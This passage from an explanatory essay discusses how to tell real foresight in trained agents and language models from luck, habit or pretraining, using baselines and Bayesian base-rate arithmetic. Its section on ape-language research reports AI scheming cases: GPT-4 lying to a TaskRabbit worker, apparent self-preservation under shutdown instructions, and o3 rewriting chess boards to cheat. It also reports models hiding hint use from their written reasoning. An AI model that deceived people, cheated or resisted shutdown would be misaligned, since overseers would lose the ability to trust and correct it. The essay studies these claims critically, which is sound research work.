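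A larger study, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), traces where models get the word "wait". It examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 cases. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began using it when developers trained them on written examples of reasoning. When a base model already used the word, reinforcement learning sometimes increased its use, in one model from about 5 to about 13 times per 1,000 tokens.

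Kou's team also tested whether a word like "wait" indicates that the model has noticed a mistake. If so, it should appear more often after an error. They took correct partial solutions, made copies with one arithmetic error inserted, and let the models continue both. In the model with 13 uses, reinforcement learning had made such words more sensitive to errors but also more likely to appear when nothing was wrong. A test like this is more informative than counting the word because it varies whether there is an error to notice.

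### Code search at equal cost

Language models can also replace random mutation in an evolutionary search. In *code evolution*, a program shows a language model some earlier solutions written as code, asks for a better one, runs and scores the result, and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improved solutions to several mathematical problems this way. An observer who credits the evolutionary process could be wrong, because the language model might have found the same solutions without it.

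*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate systems with two simple methods. *Plain sampling* asks the model for a solution from scratch many times and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without crashing, whatever their scores. Sequential sampling is similar to the control that chose parents at random in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment.

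| Tasks | Equal budget | Elaborate system | Plain sampling did at least as well | Sequential sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on the same hardware | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

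On the mathematical problems, all methods used models from the same family and the same prompts, which contained few hints. The choice of prompt matters. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square contains expert advice, and the system reached its best published result in all three runs with that prompt but in only one of three with the plain prompt. Restating another problem in a better form improved every method's results by more than the choice of method did. Some of the credit for such discoveries therefore belongs to the people who set up the problem, much as some belonged to the people who chose the rewards in Avida.

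The elaborate systems still won on some tasks. ShinkaEvolve beat both simple methods on three of the nine mathematical problems, although on circle packing it led sequential sampling by only 2.63598 to 2.63590. AIDE beat plain sampling in eight of ten competitions, so building on earlier attempts seems to help there. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had reached 593, while the simple methods reached only 438. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem because of the cost, so close results could easily change with more runs.

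*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) assesses the simple methods less favorably. It reports that they don't consistently surpass both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area, and that they do worse in its own tests, which cover three areas. The paper proposes a different simple method, which it reports to be competitive.

These comparisons show how much the outer search contributes, but they provide little evidence about foresight. Plain sampling carries nothing over from one attempt to the next, but the language model may still plan within a single attempt.

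### What the base model already knows

The same difficulty affects every comparison with a base model. A random network's success in Mountain Car shows that the detour doesn't require foresight. But a base model has learned from human text, which is full of plans, warnings, explanations and stories about people who think ahead, and it may have learned to plan from them. So if a base model sometimes produces a clever behaviour, later training did not create the ability, but the behaviour may still require foresight.

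An agent might have to delete old records from a database and make a backup first. If the base model does this in 4% of attempts and the trained agent in 90%, training has made an existing behaviour much more common, which matters for predicting what the agent will do. But the 4% doesn't show why the base model made backups. It may have done so because thousands of manuals recommend it, or because it represented what would happen if it deleted the wrong records. One could test this by telling the agent that it can undo any deletion and seeing whether it makes fewer backups. If it makes just as many, that suggests a habit, though a careful planner might still make them.

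A base model's failures are also hard to interpret, because the prompt may not get it to attempt the task. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter base model on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 0.0% with the prompt format used for R1-Zero and 38.2% when given only the question. Testing only the first format would have made it look as if later training created the ability. A fair baseline therefore requires a serious search for a prompt that works.

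### Written reasoning as evidence

Unlike simulated robots, language models can provide evidence in the form of written reasons for their actions. An agent might write "if I move the red crate first, it will block the door, so I'll start with the blue one", then move the blue crate. This looks like foresight as defined here, because the agent names a consequence and gives it as the reason for its choice.

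An agent's written reasoning is evidence of why it acted, since the text comes before the action and can influence it, but the stated reason may not be the one that determined the choice. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but the hint appeared in their written reasoning in only 20% to 30% of those cases. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may not help, because it usually rewards the final answer whether or not the reasoning explains how the model reached it.

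Researchers can test written reasoning much as they tested the plans inside the Sokoban agents. They could change the sentence about the red crate to say that the crate will hold the door open, let the agent continue, and see which crate it moves. If its choice changes, the sentence probably affects that choice. If it still moves the blue crate, the agent may have chosen that crate before it wrote anything, or it may have detected the error. An agent that writes nothing about consequences could still plan internally, as the Sokoban agents did.

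### Lessons from ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on *scheming*, a more serious kind of apparent foresight, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs from American Sign Language. She signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and the combination became famous as an invented name. But her trainers had not worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. If one random pair of signs in 5,000 suited the situation, a chimpanzee that made 50,000 random pairs would produce about ten apt ones.

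The psychologist Herbert Terrace eventually did the counting with another chimpanzee, Nim. He reviewed many hours of recordings and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. A simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until food arrived.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, much of the research on scheming has similar weaknesses. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. The story usually leaves out that a researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser. In another study, researchers counted models as cheating at chess if they altered the record of the board or made an unexpected move, which might just have been a bad one.

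They also criticise the lack of controls. A model that receives two conflicting instructions, one of them to shut down, may appear to be preserving itself if it sometimes follows the other. A control could present the same kind of conflict about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown result needs no special explanation. They recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred, and under what conditions, alongside any striking example.

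A single example can still establish that a model is capable of something. One study of deception presented its result only as an existence proof and explicitly drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. For a dangerous behaviour, an existence proof may be a good reason to take precautions before anyone has measured a rate.

The comparison with apes also has limits, because researchers can repeat an experiment on a language model a thousand times with one detail changed, which Terrace could not do with Nim. Many already report how often a behaviour occurs, and Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the resulting claims. They agree that OpenAI's o3 often attempts to cheat, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games in the chess study. They also say that scheming is possible in principle, and they want better methods because they think the risk should be taken seriously.

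Sampling the base model in the same scenarios would also be useful. Human writing contains many stories about machines that deceive their makers, and a base model may continue such a story when the scenario resembles one. If it produced the behaviour as often as the trained model, the later training would probably not be the cause. But the trained model could still be choosing its actions for their consequences, and the behaviour could do as much damage even if it weren't.

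## How far a base rate should change the estimate of foresight

Anyone who has measured a base rate still has to decide how much it should change their opinion of the trained agent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer if they can supply three numbers. Let F mean that the agent has foresight about the task, and B that it reliably shows the clever behaviour after training. Then

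P(F | B) / P(not F | B) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × [P(B | F) / P(B | not F)]

where the bar means "given". The left-hand side is the odds of foresight after seeing the behaviour, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times likelier the behaviour is with foresight than without it. A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19, so a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise it to 50%. A ratio of 1 would leave it at 5%, however impressive the behaviour looks.

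### Why the random rate is the wrong number

Using the random-search rate as P(B | not F), the probability of the behaviour without foresight, can greatly overstate the evidence for foresight. Suppose random actions produce the behaviour once in 10 million episodes, and an agent with foresight would show it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be nine million, which would raise a 5% estimate of foresight to more than 99.999%.

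The mistake is that the agent had far more than one episode. During training, a single lucky success can be enough, because the reward makes the actions that led to it more likely next time. If training keeps every lucky find, the formula for repeated tries gives

P(B | not F) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

where q is the chance of the behaviour per episode and N is the number of training episodes.

The table uses 100 million (10^8) episodes, about as many as the hide-and-seek agents needed before they used ramps. It also uses a 5% prior probability of foresight and a 90% probability of the behaviour given foresight. All these inputs are illustrative, including the chance rates.

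| Chance rate per episode | Expected lucky finds in training | P(B given no foresight) | Estimate of foresight after seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−7 | 10 | over 99.99% | 4.5% |
| 10^−8 | 1 | 63% | 7% |
| 10^−9 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 33% |
| 10^−10 | 0.01 | 1% | 83% |
| 10^−11 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 98% |

If a behaviour has a chance rate of one in 10 million, 100 million training attempts would produce it about ten times by luck, so seeing it is no evidence of foresight. If the rate were one in 10 billion, seeing the same behaviour would be strong evidence. The estimate of foresight changes most once the expected number of chance occurrences falls below one.

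The estimate in the top row should stay at 5% rather than drop to 4.5%. An agent with foresight would have had the same ten lucky finds during training, so its chance of showing the behaviour should also be close to 100%.

### When training loses a lucky find

An agent that finds a reward by chance during training does not always learn to repeat the action that earned it. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) tested DDPG, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, on a task where even the smallest step to the left earns the reward. With 10% of actions chosen at random, every episode had at least a 5% chance of success on the first step, but about 1% of 10,000 runs had not learned to go left after 100,000 steps.

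In the failed runs, the network that chooses actions had drifted to "always go right" before the reward could influence it. The second network, which estimates how good each action is, gave almost equal values to all actions near that choice, so its estimates didn't indicate which way the first network should change. Feeding the algorithm ideal examples after 20,000 steps did not help the stuck runs. All runs that found the reward in the first 50 steps learned the task, compared with 87% of those that took more than 1,600 steps to find it.

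How much this affects the estimate depends on what goes wrong. If 13% of runs get stuck for good and the rest keep every find, P(B | not F) in the top row falls to 87%, and the estimate is still about 5%. But if each find has an independent one-in-ten chance of lasting, the effective chance rate is ten times lower, and every estimate moves down one row in the table. A behaviour with a chance rate of 10^−9 would then raise the estimate to 83% instead of 33%.

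Lucky finds probably get lost in this way in large training runs. Baker and colleagues updated their hide-and-seek agents on batches of 64,000 short chunks of play, and one agent's whole episode fills only 24 chunks. Halving the batch size barely changed how many episodes the agents needed to reach ramp defence, but training never converged with a quarter or an eighth of the original size. The share of lucky finds that training keeps can therefore depend on technical settings unrelated to foresight.

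### When intermediate rewards help

Rewards for partial success have the opposite effect. Suppose a trick has three steps, each of which happens by chance in one episode in 1,000. All three happen together in only one episode in a billion, and the estimate from the table is then 33%. If the agent is rewarded for each step and training preserves the steps it has found, the whole trick takes about 3,000 episodes on average. P(B | not F) is then almost 100%, and the estimate stays at about 5%.

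Avida allows a check with real data, because nobody suspects its programs of foresight. For a program that evolved EQU with rewards for simpler functions, the correct P(B | not F) is 46%, the rate Lenski and colleagues measured under those rewards. With the same illustrative prior of 5% and P(B | F) of 90%, the estimate of foresight rises only to 9%. Using 6% instead of 46%, which is the upper bound for populations rewarded only for EQU, would raise the estimate to 44%.

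Laidlaw and colleagues found in games without chance that a learning agent may be able to tell which moves are better from the average results of random play, even without intermediate rewards. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends this to versions of the same 155 environments with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. PPO was again most likely to succeed where a few steps of calculation from the random policy's values were enough to find the best moves. So training may easily find a behaviour that random play almost never completes.

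### What zero successes rule out

Often the baseline produces no successes at all. The bound for 3,000 failed tries, about one in a thousand, extends to any number of failures n by solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left-hand side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

A baseline of one million episodes without a success therefore limits the chance rate to about 3 × 10^−6. At that rate, 100 million training episodes could still produce about 300 lucky finds, so the baseline does not rule out that luck made the behaviour practically certain to appear.

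Running the baseline for as many episodes as the training is not enough to rule out a lucky find. If the baseline has no success in 100 million episodes, the upper bound on its success rate still allows three lucky finds in training, and at that rate the chance of at least one would be 95%. To bring the bound down to 10^−10, the rate that gives a foresight estimate of 83%, the baseline would need 30 billion episodes without a success, 300 times as many as the training.

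These are worst cases, since the true rate may be far below the bound. An alternative dating back to Laplace treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the first try. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in N further tries is then N/(n + N + 1).

| Baseline episodes, all failures | Chance of a lucky find in 10^8 training episodes | Estimate of foresight |
|---|---|---|
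| 10^6 | 99% | 4.6% |
| 10^8 | 50% | 8.7% |
| 10^10 | 1% | 83% |

The starting assumption gives very little weight to tiny rates like 10^−10. Someone with good reason to expect such a rate should treat a failed baseline as stronger evidence of foresight than these figures indicate.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. Both questions apply to agents, because a baseline can miss a behaviour that its software does not measure or that takes longer than an episode.

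Episodes also differ from each other. If the chance of the behaviour in episode i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one success is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the episodes. Suppose one room in a million has a layout in which random actions succeed half the time, and no other room allows success. A baseline of 1,000 rooms will almost certainly miss that layout, while training in 100 million rooms will meet it about 100 times.

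Researchers can sometimes estimate how often such rare cases occur without waiting for one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce an unwanted answer. They fitted a line to the ten highest values, on a suitable scale, and extended it to estimate the highest value among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive, but a tenfold error in a base rate can change the estimate of foresight from 33% to 83%.

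With a language model, researchers can also calculate the probability of a particular text directly, even if it is far below one in a million. This is only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour, because the model could do the same thing with different text.

### Success at the first attempt

If an agent solves a new kind of problem at the first attempt, training cannot have reinforced an earlier lucky success on that problem, so the chance of random success in a single episode can be used directly in Bayes' rule. Suppose random play solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts and an agent with foresight solves it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 900, and a success raises the estimated probability of foresight from 5% to 98%. If the agent had instead practised the problem for 100 million episodes, success would not be evidence of foresight, because random play would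 almost certainly have produced solutions for training to reinforce.

However, a random player is the right comparison only if the trained agent has no useful habits. An agent without foresight might solve 20% of new problems because they resemble old ones. The ratio is then 4.5, and one success raises the estimate only to 19%. Three independent successes on separate problems would raise it to 83%. But a habit that solves one problem may well solve the next, so the problems should have as little in common as possible.

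### "Any clever trick" or exactly this one

Suppose a simulator contains 1,000 exploitable errors, and a random agent triggers each one once in 10 billion episodes. The chance rate for one particular error is 10^−10, which gives an estimate of foresight of 83%. The chance rate for *any* of the errors is 10^−7, which leaves the estimate at about 5%. The agent is the same in both cases, so changing the description should not change the estimate this much.

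The estimate of 83% is wrong because it compares the chance that foresight finds some error with the chance that luck finds this particular one. An agent with foresight may have a 90% chance of finding some error, but if all 1,000 are equally attractive, its chance of settling on this one is only 0.09%. An agent without foresight that keeps the first error it stumbles on has about a 0.1% chance of ending up with this one. The ratio of the first agent's chance to the second's is about 0.9, whether we count all the errors or only this one.

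A detailed description adds evidence of foresight only if foresight makes the details more likely. For example, an agent that planned its climb might fetch the only crate of the right height and ignore the others. Ideally, researchers should write the description before they see the behaviour. Nobody had predicted box surfing, so a fair description of it should be broader, such as "some new way into the fort".

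### How many agents and recordings people inspected

Inspecting many agents does not always weaken the evidence for foresight. Suppose 10,000 agents come from separate training runs, 5% of them have foresight, and researchers look for a behaviour they chose in advance. With a chance rate of 10^−10, about 450 of the 500 agents with foresight show the behaviour, and so do about 95 of the 9,500 without it. If a video shows an agent picked at random from these 545, the probability that it has foresight is still 83%.

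The number of agents does matter if foresight comes from the training method, so that either all the agents have it or none do. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 agents and publishes a video of one that shows the behaviour. Without foresight, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 would show it. A reader who knows only that there were 100 agents and at least one success should therefore raise the estimate from 5% to about 8%. If the reader also learns that the other 99 never showed the behaviour, foresight becomes extremely unlikely, because with foresight about 90 of them should have shown it.

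Choosing among recordings of a single agent causes a different problem, because B means *reliable* behaviour. If a trick happens by accident in one episode in 1,000, someone who watches recordings of 5,000 episodes has a 99% chance of seeing it, even if training never reinforced it. Nobody can correct for selection in the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected, because nobody knows how many runs there were.

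### Which search is the fair comparison

The choice of baseline can easily matter more than the arithmetic, as the gap between random actions and random networks in Mountain Car shows.

The ideal comparison is an agent trained with the same rewards, opponents, starting positions and number of episodes, but unable to represent future consequences. That inability is hard to guarantee in a large network, because training can produce planning that nobody built in, as it did in agents trained to play Sokoban. A practical substitute is a network too small to hold a plan, though it may also fail for other reasons, such as poor perception.

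A baseline of complete training runs estimates P(B | not F) directly, so nobody has to guess how many lucky finds training keeps or how much intermediate rewards help. But each run counts as only one try. If ten runs all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 26% per run, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 failures. The hide-and-seek agents took 34 hours to reach ramp defence, so 300 such runs one after another would take more than a year.

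Researchers also have to decide whether to give random search the same number of episodes as the trained agent or the same amount of compute. Matching episodes shows what luck could have found with the same amount of experience. Matching compute gives random search many more episodes, because it has no networks to update. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can give different answers. Researchers can also make the trained agent look more impressive than it is by reporting only the weakest baseline, or less impressive by trying dozens of baselines until one succeeds.

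### How the three views answer the calculation

People who attribute the behaviour to the search will probably object that the 5% prior is too high, since Morgan's canon in effect recommends a low one. With a prior of 0.1%, a chance rate of 10^−10 gives an estimate of only 8%, although a rate of 10^−12 would still raise it to 90%. Expressing the preference for simple explanations as a number lets evidence overturn it. These critics can also point out that with good intermediate rewards, the likelihood ratio is often close to 1, so the estimate stays close to the prior.

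The calculation supports using undirected search as a filter, but sets a demanding standard. When undirected search misses a behaviour, that is good evidence of foresight only if the expected number of lucky finds over the agent's training, with the same rewards, is well below one. A baseline that fails over one million episodes provides almost no evidence about an agent that trained for 100 million.

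People who separate discovering a trick from executing it can accept the arithmetic and still object that B is the wrong evidence. An agent with foresight may have found this trick by luck and now repeat it out of habit. The 83% estimate would then apply to the agent's general abilities, not to its reason for using the trick.

They would rather apply Bayes' rule to a follow-up test. Suppose that after the battery becomes harmful, an agent that climbs because of foresight would stay on the floor 80% of the time, and an agent that climbs out of habit 10%. If the agent stays on the floor, the odds of foresight rise eightfold, which raises an estimate of 5% to about 30%. These figures are also illustrative, but the test takes perhaps a few dozen episodes, compared with 30 billion for a convincing random baseline, so it seems a much better use of effort for most agents.

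### What a report should state

A reader can repeat the calculation only if the report includes the failures and the choices behind the published example. The entries below are for an imaginary study of the wall-climbing agent.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The behaviour, and when someone defined it | Reaches the ledge within 30 seconds by wedging itself between crate and wall; defined after the first sighting |
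| Training budget, rewards and starting conditions | 20 runs of 10 million episodes; 10 points for the battery and nothing for touching crates; random starting positions; no pretraining |
| How many runs learned it, and how reliably | 6 of 20 runs; in those six, 70% to 95% of episodes |
| How the authors chose the published example | The clearest of 400 recordings |
| Type and budget of each baseline | Random networks with the same architecture; 2 million episodes |
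| Successes in the baseline, and how the authors detected them | None; software checked the agent's height at every step |
| Upper bound on the chance rate | 1.5 × 10^−6 per episode |
| Assumed probabilities | 5% prior; 90% chance of the behaviour given foresight |
| Materials | Code, random seeds and all recordings |

In this example, the bound allows up to 15 lucky finds per training run, so the failed baseline is hardly evidence against luck. The six successful runs are more informative. If training keeps every find, 30% of runs would succeed at a chance rate of about 3.6 × 10^−8 per episode, which is well below the bound, so luck could explain the results. They don't fit a training method that gave every agent foresight, because about 18 of the 20 runs should then have learned to climb. Foresight might still have developed in just those six runs, and changing the battery's value would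 be an easy way to check.
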